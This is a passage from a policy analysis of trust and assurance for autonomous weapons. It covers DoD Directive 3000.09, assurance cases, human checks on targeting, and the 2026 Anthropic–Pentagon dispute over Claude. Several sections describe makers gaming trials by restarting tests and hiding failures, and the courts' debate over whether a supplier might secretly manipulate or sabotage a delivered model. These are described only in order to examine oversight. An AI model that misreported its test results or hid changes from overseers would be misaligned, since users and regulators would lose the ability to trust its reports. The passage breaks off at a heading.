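The argument is strongest for weapons with broad tasks. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The user does not know what route the robot will take or whom it will treat as hostile. A soldier can accept not knowing the route, but not knowing whom the robot will attack is much worse. Designers can reduce that uncertainty by giving a weapon a narrow task, and thin trust may then be enough.

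Handlers may also learn less from shared training than Roff and Danks hope. A dog's temperament stays the same from week to week, whereas a software update can change a weapon's behaviour overnight. Familiarity can mislead even experts. In *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), an engineer who works with underwater vehicles describes treating the vehicles "like some kind of sheepdog" and expecting an intuition they lack, despite knowing how they are programmed.

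The British guide *Principles into Practice* answers Roff and Danks by citing JSP 936, a set of UK defence rules on AI. The guide argues that transparency about how a weapon reaches its decisions can build interpersonal trust, and that continuous assessment can address unpredictability. Assessment does help with thin trust. But an explanation of a weapon's decisions is useful only if it is accurate, and soldiers also have to rely on the makers for that accuracy.

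Some researchers attribute integrity to the machine more directly. A 2020 Australian defence report by Devitt and colleagues, quoted in *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), counts a "system that intends to be ethical" as part of integrity. Buyers do not need to settle the hard question of whether a machine could ever have intentions. There is a practical reason to look for integrity in people and organisations, which, unlike a missile, can be held to account. A court can question a weapon's designers, a buyer can cancel the company's contract, and a government can dismiss the official who approved a false report.

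Hundreds of people in several companies may work on one weapon. Each may be honest about a small part of it while nobody tells the buyer how the parts fail together. Besides honest staff, an organisation therefore needs procedures that bring bad news to someone who can act on it.

### How people in defence talk about trustworthiness

Over a year, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed ten people in British defence and security, including pilots, army officers, human-factors specialists and a designer of autonomous submarines. Most defined trust in terms of reliability and confidence. Some distinguished trust from trustworthiness, and one analyst said people can distrust a system and still acknowledge that it is trustworthy.

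Attitudes to trust varied with the job. Less senior people, mostly in land forces, tended to hand over control completely once they trusted a system. One interviewee described trust that comes down the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." Pilots tended to trust a system only as far as they could understand it and take over from it. People in technical and intelligence posts preferred to keep revising their trust as they worked with a system.

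The technical staff also disagreed about predictability. One said that trust grows when a vehicle does exactly the same thing in the same environment, and falls with even slight variations. A former test engineer wanted users to stop expecting to predict every action, and instead to trust the system to achieve its outcome and understand why when it does not. That may suit a vehicle mapping the seabed, but a weapon's outcome includes everyone it hits, so the user needs to know more than whether it destroyed the target.

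Ten interviews are too few to show how attitudes vary with rank or service, and a research director at the partner organisation helped to recruit the participants. There is little other evidence to compare them with. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (King's College London, 2021) called trust within the armed forces significantly under-researched.

The answers Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard report are mostly about performance, explanation and control. The manufacturer's honesty hardly comes up, although the manufacturer supplies much of the evidence users rely on to judge the rest.

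### Integrity as a set of practices

Honest disclosure includes the failed tests and the conditions in which the weapon should not be used. Suppose a drone succeeds in 90% of trials. It has about a 5% chance of getting through a 29-trial test without a failure. But if its maker restarts the test after each failure and reports only a clean run, the maker has a 62% chance of getting one within 20 attempts, and every trial in the report would be genuine. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the maker to register each trial before it takes place.

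A contract that pays only for a run without failures gives the maker a reason to hide failed runs. The maker has a plausible excuse in the need for secrecy, since an enemy could learn from a published list of failures which camouflage works, but the maker could still show the list to the buyer's own testers. Competition also discourages makers from disclosing failures, because a company that admits to them looks worse than a rival that never looked for them.

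Separating testers from sellers matters because somebody has to decide which failures count. Leaving out a trial that an operator spoiled may be fair. But if a weapon fails 20 of 100 trials and a sales manager leaves out 10 of those failures, its success rate rises from 80% to 89% (80 of 90). An outside testing firm is less independent than it looks if the maker chooses it and can give the next contract to someone else. In secret programmes, few outsiders have the clearance to check the firm's work, and a race to deliver before a competitor leaves less time for checking.

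Employees often know about a fault before any tester does. Suppose ten engineers know of one, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it outside the team. The chance that at least one reports it is 89%. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, that figure falls to 40%. If secrecy rules also let only two of the ten learn of the fault, it falls to about 10%. The real effect could be worse, because engineers who see a colleague lose a job will probably keep quiet.

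Confidentiality clauses can frighten staff out of making even lawful reports, and staff may also stay silent if a delay would mean losing the order to a competitor. Staff on secret programmes therefore need both a promise that they won't face retaliation and an official with the clearance to hear their concerns and the power to stop deliveries.

Records of design decisions show who chose a threshold for attack, what alternatives they considered and which errors they knew about. After a wrongful attack, investigators can use them to tell a fault from a deliberate trade-off. One of the US Defense Department's 2020 principles for AI is that it should be "traceable", and the Australian report offers developers a checklist and a risk matrix, according to *Trusting technology to wage war*. But a contract may let the company withhold its records as trade secrets, and classification may keep them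 from investigators. A team that revises its drone every week to keep up with competitors may also write very little down.

Accepting liability gives a company a financial reason to fix what it finds. Suppose a fault has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm and would cost $2 million to fix. The expected harm is $5 million, so the repair is worthwhile. If the contract makes the company liable for only a fifth of the harm, its expected cost is $1 million, and it saves money by leaving the fault alone. Its expected cost falls further if secrecy keeps victims from finding out which product hit them. A bidder that accepts full liability also has to charge more than one that does not. Liability can also discourage companies from keeping good records, since a frank memo about a known weakness may later become evidence in court.

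Armed forces tend to hold the user responsible. Danks told Increment that in Western militaries whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it goes wrong, and a British Army document makes commanders "wholly accountable" for robotic systems. It is reasonable to hold commanders responsible for when and where they use a weapon, but unfair to blame them for a fault the supplier concealed.

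### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for a task that Anthropic considered beyond the model's abilities, and the military declared the company a security risk. Claude is a large language model that generates text and can carry out tasks with other software.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the defence department used the model.

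In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. One section was subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

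Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

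Anthropic replied publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve their reliability, and that the department had not accepted. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mainly on principle.

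On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and wrote that the company would not "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The department's chief information officer then gave staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose.

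Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
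| Result | Designation unlawful; wider bans blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for the company's views? | Yes | No |
| Could the department reasonably fear manipulation of Claude? | No | Yes |

The government argued in San Francisco that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". It first relied on the claim that the company kept backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with the company straight after the bans.

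*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised. Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

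The majority's fear has some technical basis, because a company with no access to a delivered model can still hide a change in the next version before delivering it. But any supplier of a trained model could do this, including companies that accept "any lawful use". An open objection may be evidence of a motive for sabotage, but an honest supplier would also object openly, and a secret saboteur would have good reason to sign the contract without complaint.

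The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against the San Francisco ruling.

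### Reliability and the right to decide

The truth of Anthropic's claim about reliability does not depend on whether the company should have a say over how the military uses Claude. Amodei's statement gives no error rates and does not specify a weapon, a target or operating conditions, so outsiders cannot check it as they could check a trial report. But Anthropic did not need such figures to decline, because those who want to use a weapon should have to show that it works. Hegseth's reported remarks at the February meeting included no evidence that Claude could do the task.

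The admission is also more credible because it was expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company might improve its reputation with other customers and its own staff, but a seller who says a product is not good enough usually has less reason to mislead than one who says it is. The claim was about the models of February 2026, and each new model needs new evidence.

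Joint research could have produced that evidence, but it might not have ended the argument, because "reliable enough" also depends on how each side weighs a wrongful attack against a missed target. Suppose both sides accepted trials showing that 97% of a weapon's identifications were right. If the department required 95% and the company 99%, they would still disagree about whether the weapon was reliable enough to use.

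The department has a good case for making that choice itself. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, while a company answers mainly to its owners. A commander also can't stop during an operation to work out whether a supplier's terms allow the next step. Anthropic argues that its engineers know best how Claude fails, and that the model can be bad at a lawful use, which a rule permitting "any lawful use" doesn't change.

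The two sides were closer on the choice of supplier than their language suggested. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it move to one. Judge Lin also held that the department was free to pick its vendor. The department's reason for going further was that it could not trust Anthropic, and the courts disagree about that reason.

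Hegseth's remark about the other vendors also illustrates how competition can discourage disclosure. Their silence might mean that their models were more reliable, that they had not tested them for this use, or that they had found the same problem and did not mention it. A buyer who counts silence in a company's favour can't tell which of these is true, and gives other companies a reason to stay silent.

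### Trustworthy against whom?

Even an honest maker may supply an army fighting an unjust war. *Trusting technology to wage war* argues that official talk of trustworthy weapons draws attention away from this possibility. The argument extends the political theorist Maja Zehfuss's claim that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war rather than restrain it. When people discuss how to build a weapon that soldiers, the public and allies will trust, they can neglect whom it will attack and for what purpose.

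The evidence comes from American, British and Australian defence documents. According to a US strategy, trust is valuable because it "enables rapid adoption" of new technology. In Britain's defence AI strategy, one immediate challenge is to ensure that ethical issues and questions of trust do not "impede" legitimate development. Another British document calls for the military to "be seen to be ethical". The Royal Australian Navy states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities". Several of the documents contrast trustworthy democracies with less scrupulous adversaries.

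Some independent evidence supports the idea that wording matters. King's College London reported that public opposition to autonomous systems falls significantly when questions give context for their use and do not frame it as a matter of life or death.

A fair reply is that parliaments, governments and courts have the mandate to decide whom a country fights, and engineers and procurement officials do not, so a manual on testing drones is unlikely to explain that decision. Better discrimination between soldiers and civilians also protects people even in an unjust war. The study concentrates on documents that use the language of trust, so it can show how officials use that language but not whether they would discuss their enemies more openly without it. The language is also less common in some settings. In *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, McFarland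 (2022) found the idea of relying on trust in the system "almost absent" from international talks on regulation, because governments concentrate on human control.

The reply is weaker where the design itself involves a political choice, which remains political even when engineers make it. A list of permitted targets reflects whom the buyer expects to fight, and a threshold for attack sets how much risk the people near those targets must bear.

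In the Anthropic dispute, too, neither side's published position limited which countries or groups fully autonomous weapons might one day attack. The ban on mass surveillance protected Americans, but Anthropic supported lawful intelligence work against foreigners. The company objected to fully autonomous weapons because of the danger to civilians and American troops, which better models could in principle remove.

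## How a weapon is approved for use

Before a weapon enters service, an official must decide whether the evidence justifies relying on it. The evidence usually comes from several sources, such as trial results, factory records, code reviews and the maker's account of known faults, and each bears on a different attribute of the weapon. Officials therefore need a way to combine the evidence. They also need rules on who must approve each weapon.

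### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim under stated conditions. Safety and cyber-security engineers routinely use assurance cases, and *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) recommends them for autonomous systems. The report comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon.

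A case has five parts. The claim states what the system will do and under what conditions. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, would establish the claim. The evidence comes from trials, analysis and inspection. The audience is whoever must use the case to make a decision. The level of confidence is how sure they need to be, given the consequences of a mistake.

Different audiences need different evidence. A commander needs justified confidence that the weapon is fit for a mission, while an operator needs to know when to rely on it. Tate illustrates this with an example from civil aviation. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may have reassured passengers, but regulators could learn nothing about the aircraft from it.

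Tate considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its task well and avoids undesirable behavior, and that the people who work with it dependably use it correctly. The last condition means that the case for trusting a system must cover how people and the system work together. Some software for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary practice it raised costs without improving detection, which testing the software alone would not have revealed.

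Tate also objects to the common idea that designers can "build in" trust. They can build a competent and reliable weapon, but people decide whether to trust it, and they need evidence suited to their own decisions. Engineers may be able to build a weapon before they can produce that evidence. In the early days of civil engineering, Tate notes, it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

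### A worked example

Suppose a maker claims that its drone "will not attack outside its assigned area". Nobody can test this claim until the maker adds conditions and a probability. A testable version is that, in a daytime flight of up to 30 minutes under the jamming described in the test plan, the drone has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking outside its area. The official who approves the drone for use wants 95% confidence that this version is true.

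The maker argues that the drone can attack outside its area only if at least one of five conditions fails.

| Condition | Permitted chance of failure per flight | Evidence | Why the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew enters the right boundary | 0.03% | Exercises with ordinary crews in a hurry | Crews at the front use a different map format |
| The drone knows its position to within 50 metres | 0.03% | Jammed flights, tracked from the ground | The enemy sends false satellite signals, which the trials left out |
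| The drone locates the target to within 20 metres | 0.02% | Calibration of every camera | A camera shifts during transport |
| The software refuses targets too close to the boundary | 0.01% | Code analysis and simulated flights | The fielded software differs from the analysed version |
| The target stays inside during the final dive | 0.01% | Timed dives at moving vehicles | Vehicles at the front move faster |

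The chance that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.1%. This holds even if the failures share a cause, so the maker does not have to assume they are independent.

The conditions also determine how far inside the boundary a target must be for the drone to attack it. A vehicle moving at 20 metres a second covers 80 metres during a 4-second dive. Adding the two location errors, 50 metres and 20 metres, gives a margin of 150 metres. If the assigned area is a square one kilometre on each side, the drone can attack only in the inner 700 by 700 metres, or 49% of the area. A maker who wants the drone to find more targets therefore has a reason to understate the errors.

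Splitting up the claim saves effort only if some of the evidence is easy to gather. Testing the whole claim in flight would take 2,995 flights without a failure, but testing the second condition alone that way would take almost 10,000, because its permitted chance of failure is smaller. However, crews can enter hundreds of boundaries at a desk in a day, and a mathematical proof can cover the software's response to every input.

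False satellite signals are probably the most serious threat to this argument. If they shift the drone's estimate of its position by 2 kilometres, it can attack far outside its area while its log shows a correct attack inside. The other four conditions all hold, so checking them would not reveal the error. Comparing the camera's view with a stored map could, unless snow has covered the landmarks. Tate warns that engineers can no longer leave safety, security and reliability to separate specialists. In this case, the safety team may test the boundary and the security team the radio, each assuming that the other has covered false signals.

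The list of conditions may also be incomplete. This one omits the cases where an enemy changes the boundary after launch, or where a drone loses its target and crashes in a village with a live warhead. The wording of the claim determines whether such a crash counts as an attack. Even if true, the claim is narrow, because a drone that stays inside its area can still hit an ambulance there.

People writing a safety case may also start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In the official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs an independent reader whose job is to look for missing conditions.

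### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons require evidence similar to that in an assurance case, though they do not use the term. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An update was due by 3 September 2026, but the department does not seem to have made a replacement public by early December.

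The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who chooses the place, time and type of target before launch might satisfy the rule. The vague wording lets one policy cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts for vehicles, but it gives testers no measurable standard.

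The rules aim to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes unacceptable harm to civilians and their property. The directive's definition of failure covers operator mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations as well as faulty code. If a missile hits a civilian transmitter that its user should have expected to be there, Wood does not count this as a malfunction, but it could be a failure under the directive. Programmes must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

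| Attribute | Main conditions in the directive |
|---|---|
| Competence | The weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets |
| Reliability | Tests under realistic conditions meet a standard that reflects the possible harm from an unintended engagement |
| Technical integrity | The weapon has protection against tampering and cyber attack, and the programme monitors changes in its data, surroundings and use |
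| Integrity of the makers | Relevant staff can audit the technology and its data sources |

The condition on makers is the weakest. An auditor can inspect a dataset, but the directive does not explicitly require makers to disclose failed trials or known faults.

Another rule, similar to the claim in the worked example, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator, though stopping is the only option for a drone that has lost its radio link.

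Before fielding, a programme must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Testers must then check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features, so each correction creates more testing.

### Who reviews, and what is exempt

Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those reviewed.

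Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The exemption also covers some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

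The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. This matters for a drone such as the Altius, whose users choose its level of autonomy. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval, and commanders may not use a weapon outside its exemption without that approval. Enforcing this rule requires someone to notice when users switch on the autonomous mode.

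Outsiders cannot judge how strictly officials apply the directive. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of specific weapons, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department still disclosed little. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process without imposing major new limits.

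CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Reviewers would then examine the software that makes the decision to strike. But CSIS's definition, like the Pentagon's, covers only systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would still exclude software that recommends a thousand targets for a person to approve, even if the person had only seconds for each.

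### Legal review and Britain's JSP 936

A weapon can pass its engineering tests and still be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

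Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For a rifle, the last question depends mostly on the barrel and sights, since the soldier chooses whom to shoot. For an autonomous weapon, it also depends on the recognition software, so reviewers need to know the software's error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them. They can then approve the weapon for only some uses, such as attacks on ships in the open sea.

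No international body checks states' Article 36 reviews, and states do not have to publish them. The article also does not specify how large a software update must be before a weapon counts as new. A lawyer who approved a drone in January may have no reason to review it again in June, after its software has been retrained five times.

Britain, which has joined the treaty, also has a policy on AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles, including reliability, into duties for the people who run AI projects. The main branches of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upward. The reliability principle requires a system to perform within acceptable limits, and staff must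 keep reviewing those limits as the system learns or is used in new settings.

JSP 936 applies to military AI in general, so unlike the American directive, it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons that attack them. Both documents leave officials to decide what is acceptable for each system.

### Reliability and predictability in the UN talks

International negotiators have not agreed on a minimum standard either. The characterization of autonomous weapons that governments adopted on 4 September 2026 describes what such a weapon does but sets no level of reliability or predictability. Guiding principles from 2019 call for risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment. A 2023 report by the same UN group adds that, when necessary, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and train operators.

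These limits can make a weapon more predictable, but predictability is not the same as reliability. A drone that identifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time is fairly reliable, but if its errors follow no pattern that its users can see, nobody can predict which vehicle it will misidentify. A missile that always homes in on the strongest radio source is very predictable, even in places where that makes it unreliable at hitting military radars.

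Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A treaty with such a ban would have to specify who must be able to predict the effects, and how accurately. Governments could address this as they work on the planned international instrument.

### What changed in Washington in 2025 and 2026

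In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed services run most trials themselves, so the immediate effect is less independent scrutiny of test plans and results.

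The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* followed in January 2026. It requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and lets a Barrier Removal Board waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

The 30-day target mainly affects general-purpose models, which are more likely to recommend targets than to steer a drone. The waiver power could affect weapons directly, because Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than law, and the board could waive it. The board can't waive the federal law that requires operational testing before a major weapons programme enters full production, but many small drones cost too little to count as major programmes.

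On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which makes assurance one of four pillars of AI policy, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability much as engineers do. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This requirement is demanding because testers can't list every condition the designers did not intend.

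The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires an annual review of the directive. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods, some of which may stay secret.

Another provision protects technical integrity by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The provision is clearly a response to the dispute with Anthropic. It stops a supplier from altering a tested weapon without notice, but it would also stop an honest supplier from switching off a version in which it had just found a dangerous fault.

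Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The first objection is slightly too strong, since the memorandum requires the defense secretary and intelligence chiefs to write an assurance strategy and test methods. But someone must then run the tests, and under the memorandum a planned AI test range is "subject to the availability of appropriations".

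On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A new command of this kind needs legislation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". If it also judges its own test results, it will be under pressure both to deliver drones and to find fault with them.

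In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill also sets criteria for testing. If these became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The repository would be more useful if it also recorded how often troops used each weapon, because calculating a failure rate requires both numbers.

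### Speed and testing capacity

Officials argue that slow approval is dangerous. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the new command as a response to a buying system that has not kept pace with technology. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November memo has a similar aim for weapons that shoot down drones. A base that waits a year for such a weapon has to face any drone attacks without it. The White House also argues that rivals are deploying autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

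CSIS adds that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, and that the United States can't keep up by deliberating. It recommends experimenting with autonomy in American exercises now, with systematic evaluation after each mission. Another argument for speed is that the enemy keeps changing its jamming, so a two-year test programme may produce excellent evidence about conditions that no longer apply.

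Kane and Chaudhry agree that many barriers were overdue for removal, but they complain that the capacity to evaluate AI has not grown with the number of systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon expanded the list of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. The department also missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

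When a test organisation has less capacity for each version of a drone, the official approving it knows less about its reliability, even if the drone is just as good. For example, an organisation that can run 3,000 trials a year and tests one drone that changes every quarter can give each version 750 trials. If none fails, that is enough to show a reliability of 99.6% with 95% confidence. If the organisation tests eight drones that change every month, each version gets about 31 trials, which can show only 91%. If it then loses half its capacity, the figure falls to about 82%.

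In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, because an allied country could respond by restricting American bases or overflights. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might increase the risk to American troops.

The case for speed supports testing faster, with more testers, automated trials and assurance cases that show which old evidence still applies. Weapons are multiplying and changing more often, so speed is a poor reason to have fewer independent testers. Hegseth may be right that some of the test office's work was redundant, but cutting that work would free staff to test new systems only if the office kept them.

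A programme that is short of test evidence can also get approval more easily by having an operator select every target. The weapon then counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, but its safety depends heavily on whether the operator notices the software's mistakes.

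## Why a human check catches fewer errors than expected

Having a person approve every target prevents wrong attacks only if that person rejects the wrong targets, and the person's overall accuracy doesn't measure how often they do. Suppose 5% of the targets that a decision-support system recommends are wrong. An operator who approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches no errors. So if an operator is right 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that only 10% of the wrong recommendations, or 0.5% of all recommendations, will lead to a wrong attack.

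### The joint error rate

What matters is how often the operator accepts a recommendation when it is wrong:

P(wrong attack) = P(machine wrong) × P(person accepts, given machine wrong)

If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and the operator accepts 10% of the wrong ones, 0.5% of all recommendations lead to a wrong attack. If the operator accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 3% do, even though the software is the same.

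Improving the software helps less than expected if operators also become more likely to accept its errors. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, while the share of errors that operators accept rises from 20% to 90%. The share of recommendations that lead to a wrong attack falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%.

Acceptance can rise this much even if the operators stay just as alert. Suppose the old software made 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Forty were obvious, such as a bus labelled as a tank, and operators accepted one of them. Ten were subtle, and operators accepted nine. In total, they accepted 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%. If engineers fix all the obvious errors, operators accept nine of the remaining ten, or 90%. The operators were already catching 39 of the 40 errors that the engineers removed.

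Noticing an error is also not enough to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. If an operator notices 80% of errors, objects to 80% of those, and succeeds in stopping the attack 80% of the time after objecting, only 51% of the errors are stopped. The paper warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

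### The cost of rejecting right advice

Operators also reject some correct recommendations. Suppose they reject 10% of these, and that a wrong attack counts as much as 19 missed targets, one of the values used earlier to set a threshold. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations, with the loss measured in missed targets.

| Wrong recommendations | Share of these accepted | Wrong attacks | Right attacks rejected | Loss without a check | Loss with a check |
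|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 95 | 950 | 190 |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 95 | 950 | 665 |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 95 | 950 | 285 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 99 | 190 | 270 |

When operators accept 10% of the errors, the check doubles the total number of mistakes, from 50 to 100, but cuts the loss by four-fifths. With the better software and 90% acceptance, the check does more harm than good. If e is the software's error rate, a the share of errors accepted, r the share of right recommendations rejected and w the weight of a wrong attack, a check is worthwhile only when:

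w × e × (1 − a) > (1 − e) × r

This holds in the first case as long as operators reject less than 90% of correct recommendations, and in the last case only if they reject no more than about 2%.

The table assumes that the advice is always to attack. If the right advice is to hold fire, rejecting it can cause a wrong attack. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), this happened when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

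Algorithm aversion, or unjustified rejection of a machine's advice, can substantially reduce accuracy even in a simple task. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment on detecting lies. People who saw the predictions of a model that was right about 90% of the time reached only 76% accuracy, so they would have done better by accepting every prediction.

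### Why people accept wrong advice

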